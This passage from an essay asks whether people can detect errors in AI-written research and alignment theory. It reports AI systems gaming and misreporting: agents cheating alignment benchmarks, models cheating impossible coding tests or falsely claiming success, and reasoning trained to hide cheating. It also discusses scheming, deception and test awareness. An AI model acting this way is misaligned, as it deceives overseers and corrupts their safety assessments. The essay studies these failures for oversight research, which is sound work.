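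Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious faults in the training. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could not identify the correct answers. The model being trained was given only the beginning of the passage, which in more than 85% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct. Wen's team told them that the limited information was intentional, because human evaluators also work with limited information, but the original paper had not mentioned this.

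Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, using the full passages, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. They attribute the original result entirely to the missing text, but their own check does not support this. When they cut the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the original model did not improve, but something else contributed to its decline.

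They did not repeat the part with human evaluators, and they accept that training on human approval can reward misleading people. Wen and colleagues' figures are still evidence that people accept more wrong answers from a model trained to persuade a judge who cannot see the correct answer, but they are poor evidence that ordinary training produces such models, at least when raters have enough information to recognise a correct answer.

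### Research ideas before and after someone tried them

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, checked whether research ideas were as good as experts had thought. The ideas were new ways of wording instructions to language models, some from human researchers and some from an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In an earlier study, experts had scored the ideas without knowing which came from the AI, and had preferred the AI's.

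Si and colleagues then paid 43 researchers to carry out one randomly assigned idea each. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote a short paper about it. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The average scores, out of 10, were:

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
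| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI's ideas also had lower final scores, but with only 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones, that difference could be due to chance.

Before the experiments, reviewers often had to assume that a method would work. One wrote that an idea would deserve publication if the experiments showed a significant improvement. Afterwards, reviewers could see the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that earlier reviewers had almost entirely overlooked. Part of the AI's early advantage came from ambitious plans. Six of its proposals included evaluations by people, such as native speakers of several languages,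 but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. Excluding these six proposals did not change the main result.

Experts also had trouble telling from reading the ideas which would do well. For most measures, an idea's score before the experiment was only weakly related to its score afterwards. The AI ideas that had seemed more exciting beforehand tended to get lower excitement scores afterwards. The sample is too small to measure these relationships precisely, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model. Still, the reviewers had this trouble even though they worked in the field and the ideas were simple enough to try within three months.

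### Two AI papers and the researchers who knew the questions

Reviewers did better in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, where they had studied the same question themselves. The research team gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect that new data differ from the data a model was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its running costs and further credit for experiments. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

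The papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 ("strong reject") to 6 ("strong accept"). The reviewers found the experiments poorly justified and the writing hard to follow. One agent had tested a few possible signals inside a model and found that they did not work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called it "a huge leap" for the agent to conclude that no such signal existed.

Both reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and were among the study's authors. These are reasons to expect harsh scores, but the faults they described were specific enough for others to check. A larger limitation is that both papers were bad, so rejecting them does not show that a reviewer would also catch a wrong paper that was well argued, or accept a good one.

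The same problem affects the study's AI reviewers. The agents submitted drafts to a separate AI reviewer about fifteen times. It raised many of the faults that the human experts found and never recommended acceptance, but a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same acceptance record. The agents mostly responded to criticism by adding caveats, and they gave too much weight to another AI reviewer that had recommended accepting their early drafts.

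Few reviewers have spent months on the question a paper addresses. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent some submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and repeating the process would have led to the rejection of about half of the accepted papers. People wrote those submissions, so reviewers' inconsistency is not limited to AI-written work.

### Mathematical proofs and formal checking

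A reader can in principle settle whether a mathematical proof is right by checking every step. In *Gödel Test*, Feldman and Karbasi (2025) gave GPT-5 five simple problems from their own field, combinatorial optimisation. They supplied one or two relevant papers with each problem but withheld the answer they expected.

GPT-5 produced nearly correct solutions to the three easier problems. For one of these, it reached a different result from the one the researchers had conjectured, and when they checked, they found that their conjecture was false. It failed on the fourth problem, which required combining results from two papers. On the fifth, it proposed the same algorithm the researchers had in mind but failed to analyse it correctly.

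An expert could have accepted the wrong proof in the fifth answer, because recognising the right algorithm would have given them good reason to trust the rest. Feldman and Karbasi found the fault because they examined the reasoning in detail, but five problems are too few to estimate how often mathematicians would miss one.

Mathematicians also miss errors in one another's proofs. Kulkarni (2026), in *Early Discoveries of Algorithm II*, describes an AI agent that found a counterexample to a claim, published in 2020, that a method for combining people's data protected their privacy. The counterexample had only three items and was much easier to check than the original proof.

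Formal checking can catch errors in a proof without relying on a reader to notice them. Someone writes the theorem and its proof in a precise language such as Lean, and a program checks that each step follows from the previous ones and from accepted axioms. A persuasive style doesn't affect the result. If the program accepts the proof, the formal statement is almost certainly true, no matter who or what wrote it.

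People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone left out "greater than 2", Lean would accept a disproof, because 2 is not the sum of two primes. The disproof would be valid but irrelevant to Goldbach's conjecture.

Formal statements allow AI systems to work on far more problems than people could referee. *OEIS Open* (2026) used 492 unsolved conjectures about number sequences, which earlier researchers had automatically translated into formal language. AI agents resolved 147 of them at up to $50 each. Based on a random subset, the researchers estimate that the best models would resolve about 216 at $200 each. Readers can rely on the program that checks the proofs, but it does not check whether the translations are accurate.

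Formal checking also cannot show whether a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" on the site meant only that he did not know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that GPT-5 had found existing solutions in the literature.

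### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that an independent panel of mathematicians advised on the release but did not endorse the results.

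The first errors emerged within a day. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error (a plus in place of a minus, or the reverse). The error invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two others that depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to correct proofs, statements, assumptions and citations.

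Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits experts, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's claim that its own audit found the problems. If OpenAI is right, the withdrawals are not evidence that outside readers catch such errors.

The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are about 2% of the collection. This figure counts only problems that somebody has found, so it is not an error rate. In late November, Infobae reported that about 42% of the main results had a formal proof in Lean. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the proofs without a Lean version.

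Some of the manuscripts are also hard to read. Infobae, reporting in Spanish, quoted Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University as calling some of them "AI garbage" and saying he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Bauerschmidt's reaction suggests that mathematicians could wrongly dismiss correct proofs because they are badly written. Lean can verify such a proof, but it does not give mathematicians an explanation they can use in other work.

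The collection could eventually provide an error rate. OpenAI promises to record corrections as new versions and keep the old ones public, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Mathematicians could take a random sample of the proofs without Lean versions, have several readers check each one separately, then formalise the proofs to see which errors the readers missed.

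AI systems can already write papers faster than people can review them. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that produced 100 papers in 228 hours, or one every 2.3 hours. The reviewers in Si and colleagues' study spent an average of 52.5 minutes on each short paper. At that rate, four reviews of each paper would take 3.5 hours, so keeping up with one system running continuously would require more than one person reviewing at all times.

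### Benchmarks as judges of alignment research

For some alignment research, a benchmark can replace the expert reader. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), Claude searched for training methods to reduce deception, sycophancy and eight other faults. For each fault, five AI agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed methods, tried them on small language models and saw how the methods scored.

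The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

If training raised a model's score from 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, the method had closed half the gap. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of the shares closed on several benchmarks. Unlike an ordinary average, this mean is zero if any share is zero, so a method that closed none of the gap on one benchmark could not make up for it by doing very well on the others.

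The researchers took other precautions against misleading scores. Each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before it saw the result, so it could not adjust the explanation to fit. The researchers also used a benchmark that the agents never saw to test whether the improvement carried over. On that benchmark, the top-scoring method did better than the untrained model for all ten faults.

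Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, covering seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favoured the AI, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the AI's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

Agents were caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, some made training data that imitated the benchmark, and some hid a step that broke the rules. The true rate could be higher, because this counts only detected cheating.

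In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a version of the study for Anthropic's blog, Chen, Wen and Kirchner write that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". The paper more accurately says only that benchmarks or evaluations chosen beforehand decide this, because people chose the benchmarks and language models graded some of the answers. As with the heart-rhythm drugs, a better score matters only if the measurement captures what people care about.

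### Alignment theory without a test

None of these studies tests whether experts can recognise a wrong theory of alignment when neither an experiment nor a proof can check it. To count how often people accept wrong work, researchers have to know which work is wrong. Wen and colleagues had an answer key, Si and colleagues had the ideas carried out, and mathematicians can check a proof step by step. Nobody yet has a comparable way to check a theory about AI systems that do not exist.

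The closest evidence is TASTE, the benchmark for which AI safety researchers compared AI-written research proposals and agreed only 53% of the time before discussion. Agreement is not accuracy, but it limits how accurate the researchers can have been. If one of two proposals really is better and two researchers choose differently, exactly one of them is right. Even if they were right every time they agreed, their average accuracy would be at most

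53% + (47% / 2) = 76.5%

The real figure is probably lower, since people who agree can both be wrong. If all the researchers were equally accurate and made their mistakes independently, an accuracy of about 62% would produce 53% agreement, because 0.62² + 0.38² is about 0.53. A coin toss would be 50% accurate. This calculation also assumes that the researchers shared a standard by which one proposal in each pair was better, but they may not have.

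## What the history implies for AI-written alignment theory

Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI agents could produce research that convinces people a dangerous AI system is safe, even if none of the agents is trying to deceive anyone. They expect reviewers to make the kinds of mistakes that whole scientific fields have made before, and they think AI will make those mistakes harder to find. Carlsmith is more hopeful because researchers can experiment on AI systems much faster than doctors can on patients.

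### Safety assessments without sabotage

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps make the next one safe. People first confirm that the current agents are not scheming, which means pursuing a hidden objective. The agents and human researchers then study the next generation and estimate the probability that it is scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the developer deploys the new agents, which help assess their successors.

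Work on alignment theory includes what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. A task is fuzzy if it has no clear criterion for success. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise if people systematically misjudge it. One likely example is deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a far more capable one.

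People also make errors in such tasks, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI errors to be harder to catch. Agents make mistakes that people rarely make, so reviewers may not look for them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model being tested that it is in a test. Agents may also use arguments that no person can follow, and may write so much that reviewers have to rush.

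Current systems already misrepresent their work. On impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of attempts. The developers could count these cases because they knew the tasks were impossible, but someone reviewing a new theory of alignment doesn't know in advance whether it is correct.

### Selecting theories for approval

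Training on human approval rewards research that looks correct to the people who judge it. If those people cannot reliably recognise errors, training will tend to leave the errors they miss.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose that AI systems write 1,000 theories, of which 100 are right, and that reviewers pass 80% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Training then tunes the wrong theories until half of them pass:

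| | Right theories passed | Wrong theories passed | Share of passed theories that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| After tuning | 80 | 450 | 15% |

The reviewers might notice that they were passing three times as many theories, but they could take this as a sign that AI had become better at research.

A second reviewer who makes independent mistakes at the same rates would raise the share of accepted theories that are right from 47% to 88% before tuning, but only from 15% to 22% afterward. If both reviewers miss the same errors, the second adds nothing.

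In the example, training makes theories more persuasive without making more of them right. If it also raised the number of right theories from 100 to 500, then 400 right theories and 250 wrong ones would pass, and 62% of the theories that passed would be right. The danger therefore depends on whether training improves persuasiveness faster than accuracy, and nobody has measured this for alignment theory.

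People also tailor their work to an audience. The president of Britain's Eugenics Society asked Fisher for a paper that doctors would find hard to understand. But he then had to wait for the result, whereas training can adjust an AI system after every judgement of its output.

### Ten papers with one shared assumption

Even if every paper is sound, people can combine them wrongly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new agent is not scheming but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten may be wrong.

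Suppose, for illustration, that the odds of scheming are even at first and that each paper halves them. Ten independent papers would reduce the probability to about 0.1%. Now suppose that all ten need the same assumption, that there is still a 10% chance that it is false, and that the papers are worthless if it is. The probability of scheming is then

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% = about 5%

This estimate is about fifty times higher than the first. One good test of the assumption might bring it below 5%, but a hundred more papers that rely on the same assumption would not.

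Many geneticists believed that feeble-mindedness was hereditary, but they relied on the same few collections of pedigrees. Researchers in Australia and Austria, by contrast, treated ulcers with different combinations of drugs, so a fault in one trial was unlikely to affect the other. Like the geneticists, AI agents may have sources of error in common, including training data, methods and even the underlying model, and their human reviewers may share biases too.

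Bowkis and colleagues suggest training an agent to condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can check carefully. They would score these studies by how well another agent could use them to predict the conclusions of the original research. People would have less to read, but the new studies could repeat a false assumption from the originals.

### Correction by repeated trial

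Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment research can correct itself by repeated trial, as other sciences have. Charlie Griffin of the UK AI Security Institute explains why in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026). The most direct way to learn whether something works is to try it, but by the time a drug is seen to fail, the patient may be dead. A petri dish experiment is safe but may not predict what happens in a patient.

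A developer that wants an AI system to make money can increase the risk gradually by letting it trade with imaginary money before real money. Failure may be expensive, but the developer can usually try again. Griffin thinks alignment may not allow this gradual approach, since nobody can release a misaligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, to see what it does. Carlsmith similarly says that a developer can repeat a failed training run but might not get a second attempt after a flawed safety assessment.

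Developers can still correct small, visible failures by trial and error. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike of Anthropic reports that early versions of Claude Opus 4 showed record rates of deception, most of which Anthropic mitigated before release. Griffin's argument applies to failures that people notice only once the damage is severe. How many such failures occur depends partly on whether AI capabilities improve gradually or in sudden jumps, which Griffin considers an open question.

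### Carlsmith's case for experiments

Carlsmith thinks people can improve their judgement of AI-written theory before they have to rely on it. Alignment researchers have unusually good access to what they study, because they can observe an AI system's behaviour and internal workings and run experiments at computer speed. People can check such experiments fairly well. If AI agents ran many of them, some could test ways of judging theoretical work.

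One such method is debate, in which one AI system argues for the true answer to a question, another argues for a false one, and a person who does not know the answer decides between them. Researchers could keep recent string theory results out of the systems' training, then test whether physicists from other fields can reach those results with AI help. They could also put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and test whether readers notice more of them with AI help. Researchers could measure error rates directly in such experiments because they would know the right answers in advance.

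Carlsmith admits that these methods may not be enough. A large team of untrained workers probably couldn't evaluate new work in string theory, no matter how the task was divided. When people can't judge the work itself, he suggests studying the system that produced it. Researchers could train a system on easy physics problems, test it on harder ones, and use the results to predict how well it will do on problems too hard for them to check. This fails if the system is deliberately manipulating the evidence.

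Bowkis and colleagues see two gaps in this programme. The first is that nobody can confirm that good performance carries over to a task whose results people cannot evaluate. The second is that dividing a hard judgement into smaller ones leaves the problem of combining the answers, which may share errors, as in the example of the ten papers. Bowkis and colleagues still propose experiments like those Carlsmith proposes, including one in which an agent hides errors in a collection of papers and people try to find them with other agents' help.

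Leike is also hopeful because he thinks people need only build an AI researcher that is as good as they are and that they can trust, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. He expects them to understand its work because alignment is their own field. The historical cases weaken this argument, since many chemists accepted phlogiston and many physicists accepted Kelvin's vortex theory even though they understood the papers. Leike also reports that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, although he thinks many areas of alignment research can do without them because researchers have found ways to measure progress.

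### Conceptual errors in ordinary science

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected that ordinary science also depends on conceptual thinking. The commenter had looked up how long the body takes to reabsorb the chemicals that nerve cells release as signals, and found two answers, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Repeating the measurements would probably have confirmed both. The commenter suspected that the shorter time was how long the chemical took to drift out of the gap between two cells, and that researchers had wrongly assumed it left mainly by reabsorption.

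Carlsmith replied that this was not conceptual research in his sense, because scientists could probably test the reader's explanation. The reader answered that people can usually confirm a flaw that an AI system points out, but cannot confirm its claim that a theory is complete.

This answer identifies a limit of checking that also applied to Kelvin's statement that no other theory of matter was possible. No experiment of his time could have shown that nobody would ever think of quantum mechanics. The objection also slightly weakens the grounds for Carlsmith's optimism about experimental work, since an AI system could run an experiment correctly but misunderstand what it measured.

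Another reader suggested that some scientists recognise the truth early from indirect evidence, then collect more until their colleagues have to agree. In philosophy no such evidence arrives, so bad ideas survive. Continental drift fits this account fairly well, but before the magnetic surveys of the 1960s, geologists had no reliable way to tell who had unusually good judgement and who was merely confident.

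### How the two situations differ

The main differences between the historical cases and AI-written theory are:

| | Historical cases | AI-written alignment theory |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Experts often had decades to examine a theory | Developers may release new systems every few months |
| Volume | Usually a few rival theories at a time | Possibly thousands of papers |
| Who selects the theories | Authors, colleagues and institutions | The same groups, after training has favoured what people approve of |
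| Shared origin of errors | Common teachers, data and assumptions | All of these, and often the same AI model |
| Access to experiments | Often slow, expensive or impossible | Fast on present systems, impossible on future ones |
| Cost of a late correction | Wasted work, or harm to patients | Possibly a disaster that nobody can reverse |

AI research's only clear advantage over these earlier communities is its access to experiments, which helps most with theories about present systems. Experiments on present systems do little to test a theory that applies only to far more capable ones. Many theories about more capable systems also imply something about present ones. Reviewers could require that an AI-written theory include predictions about present systems before anyone runs the experiments.

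AI agents can write many papers quickly, which can help or harm alignment research. They can also look for mistakes quickly, and researchers can ask several different systems to check the same theory. But systems from different developers learn from much of the same text, so their agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems.

The interests have not changed much. New Jersey saved money by believing Cotton's figures, and an AI company with a finished product would benefit from a finding that the product is safe.

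The last row of the table matters most for how strict reviewers should be. Lobotomy irreversibly harmed the people who had it, but later patients benefited when doctors stopped performing it. If an AI system did enough damage, people might not get a comparable chance to apply what they had learned.

### Alignment proxies as surrogate endpoints

An alignment proxy, such as a score on an honesty test, can improve while the outcome people care about does not, just as the count of extra heartbeats can in heart medicine.

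Carlsmith cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) that found this kind of failure. They trained a model not to reveal bad intentions in its written reasoning, which hid the model's cheating but did not remove it. The written reasoning had been a useful sign of cheating until the training targeted it.

AI systems also pose a problem that heart patients did not, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Leike says Anthropic's main measure of alignment is an automated audit. One AI agent tries to provoke bad behaviour, for example by telling the model that someone is about to shut it down, and another AI system judges the response. Leike calls the measure very imperfect but the best available.

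Anthropic found that one set of training data had made Claude Opus 4.5 much more likely to recognise tests. After the team removed that data, the model recognised tests less often and also behaved better. Leike concludes that awareness of tests explains little of the improvement in Anthropic's models. The experiment is stronger evidence than a better score alone, because the team looked for another explanation and tried to rule it out. But the measurements came from tests, so they cannot show how the model would behave given a real opportunity to do serious harm.

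The comparison with medicine is least exact when researchers try to validate a proxy. Doctors could check Prentice's conditions for a surrogate by counting deaths, but alignment researchers cannot safely observe the outcome they most want to prevent. They can, however, give a model a hidden objective and see whether a test detects it, as Samuel Marks and colleagues did in 2025, whereas doctors could not have given patients a fatal heart condition to test their measurements.

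Such experiments can show that a proxy fails, or that it detects the kinds of misalignment researchers know how to create, but it may still miss other kinds. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* points out that the misaligned models people have encountered so far were the easy cases, because anyone could readily verify that they were misaligned. A proxy that works on those models may fail on a system whose misbehaviour is harder to recognise, just as a surrogate that works for one class of drugs may fail for another.

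The medical cases suggest choosing proxies that are close to the cause of the problem. Viral load worked well as a proxy for HIV drugs because the virus causes the disease. Measuring what happens inside an AI system may therefore be more reliable than judging its answers, but only if researchers can identify which internal processes cause misaligned behaviour, which they have not yet done.

### Whether settled concepts would expose the errors

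Some errors might be easier to catch if researchers agreed on what words such as "goal", "agent" and "alignment" mean. Reviewers may disagree about a theory only because they want it to explain different things. Foundational research tries to make such terms precise, and Carlsmith lists several attempts, including formal definitions of agency and a mathematical account of how to reason about statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

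History provides some support for stating theories precisely. Mendel's law implied definite proportions, so Kolmogorov could show that Ermolaeva's peas agreed with it. Freud's critics had a harder task, since he gave no rule for when a feeling would appear as its opposite. When a theory is precise, even a reader who distrusts its author can work out what it implies and look for a contradiction. This would be especially useful for AI-written theory, because the reader could check the derivation without being swayed by how well the system writes.

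Vortex-atom theorists had a clear concept of a vortex, and the theorems they took from Helmholtz were correct. Their mistake was to assume that atoms were vortices, and the theorems could not be used to test that assumption. Punnett and Fisher likewise calculated correctly from the false assumption that a single gene caused feeble-mindedness. A formal theory of AI goals could have the same fault if real systems contain nothing that matches its definition of a goal.

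Clear mathematics did help to end the vortex atom theory. Reynolds could show that the thin-ring version gave the wrong speed of sound, and Kelvin could look for a proof of stability and realise he did not have one. Physicists abandoned the theory within about twenty-five years, whereas psychoanalysis, with its looser concepts, dominated American psychiatry for decades without a test that its supporters accepted. Two cases prove little, but they fit the idea that precision makes errors easier to find without making them less likely.

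Experts can also settle on concepts for reasons other than truth. DSM-III helped psychiatrists agree on diagnoses by defining disorders by their symptoms, and left the causes open. Alignment researchers could similarly agree to define honesty as a high score on a particular test. They would disagree less often but be no better at judging whether an AI system was honest outside the test.

Concepts sometimes become clear only after experiments. Chemists agreed on what a simple substance was largely because of Lavoisier's weighings and the discovery that water is a compound. Alignment researchers may likewise be unable to settle their terms before judging theories. Bowkis and colleagues call for a detailed theoretical and experimental understanding of how training on tasks people can check affects performance on tasks they can't. Such a theory could make precise predictions about present systems,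 which researchers could test before relying on the theory for more capable ones.
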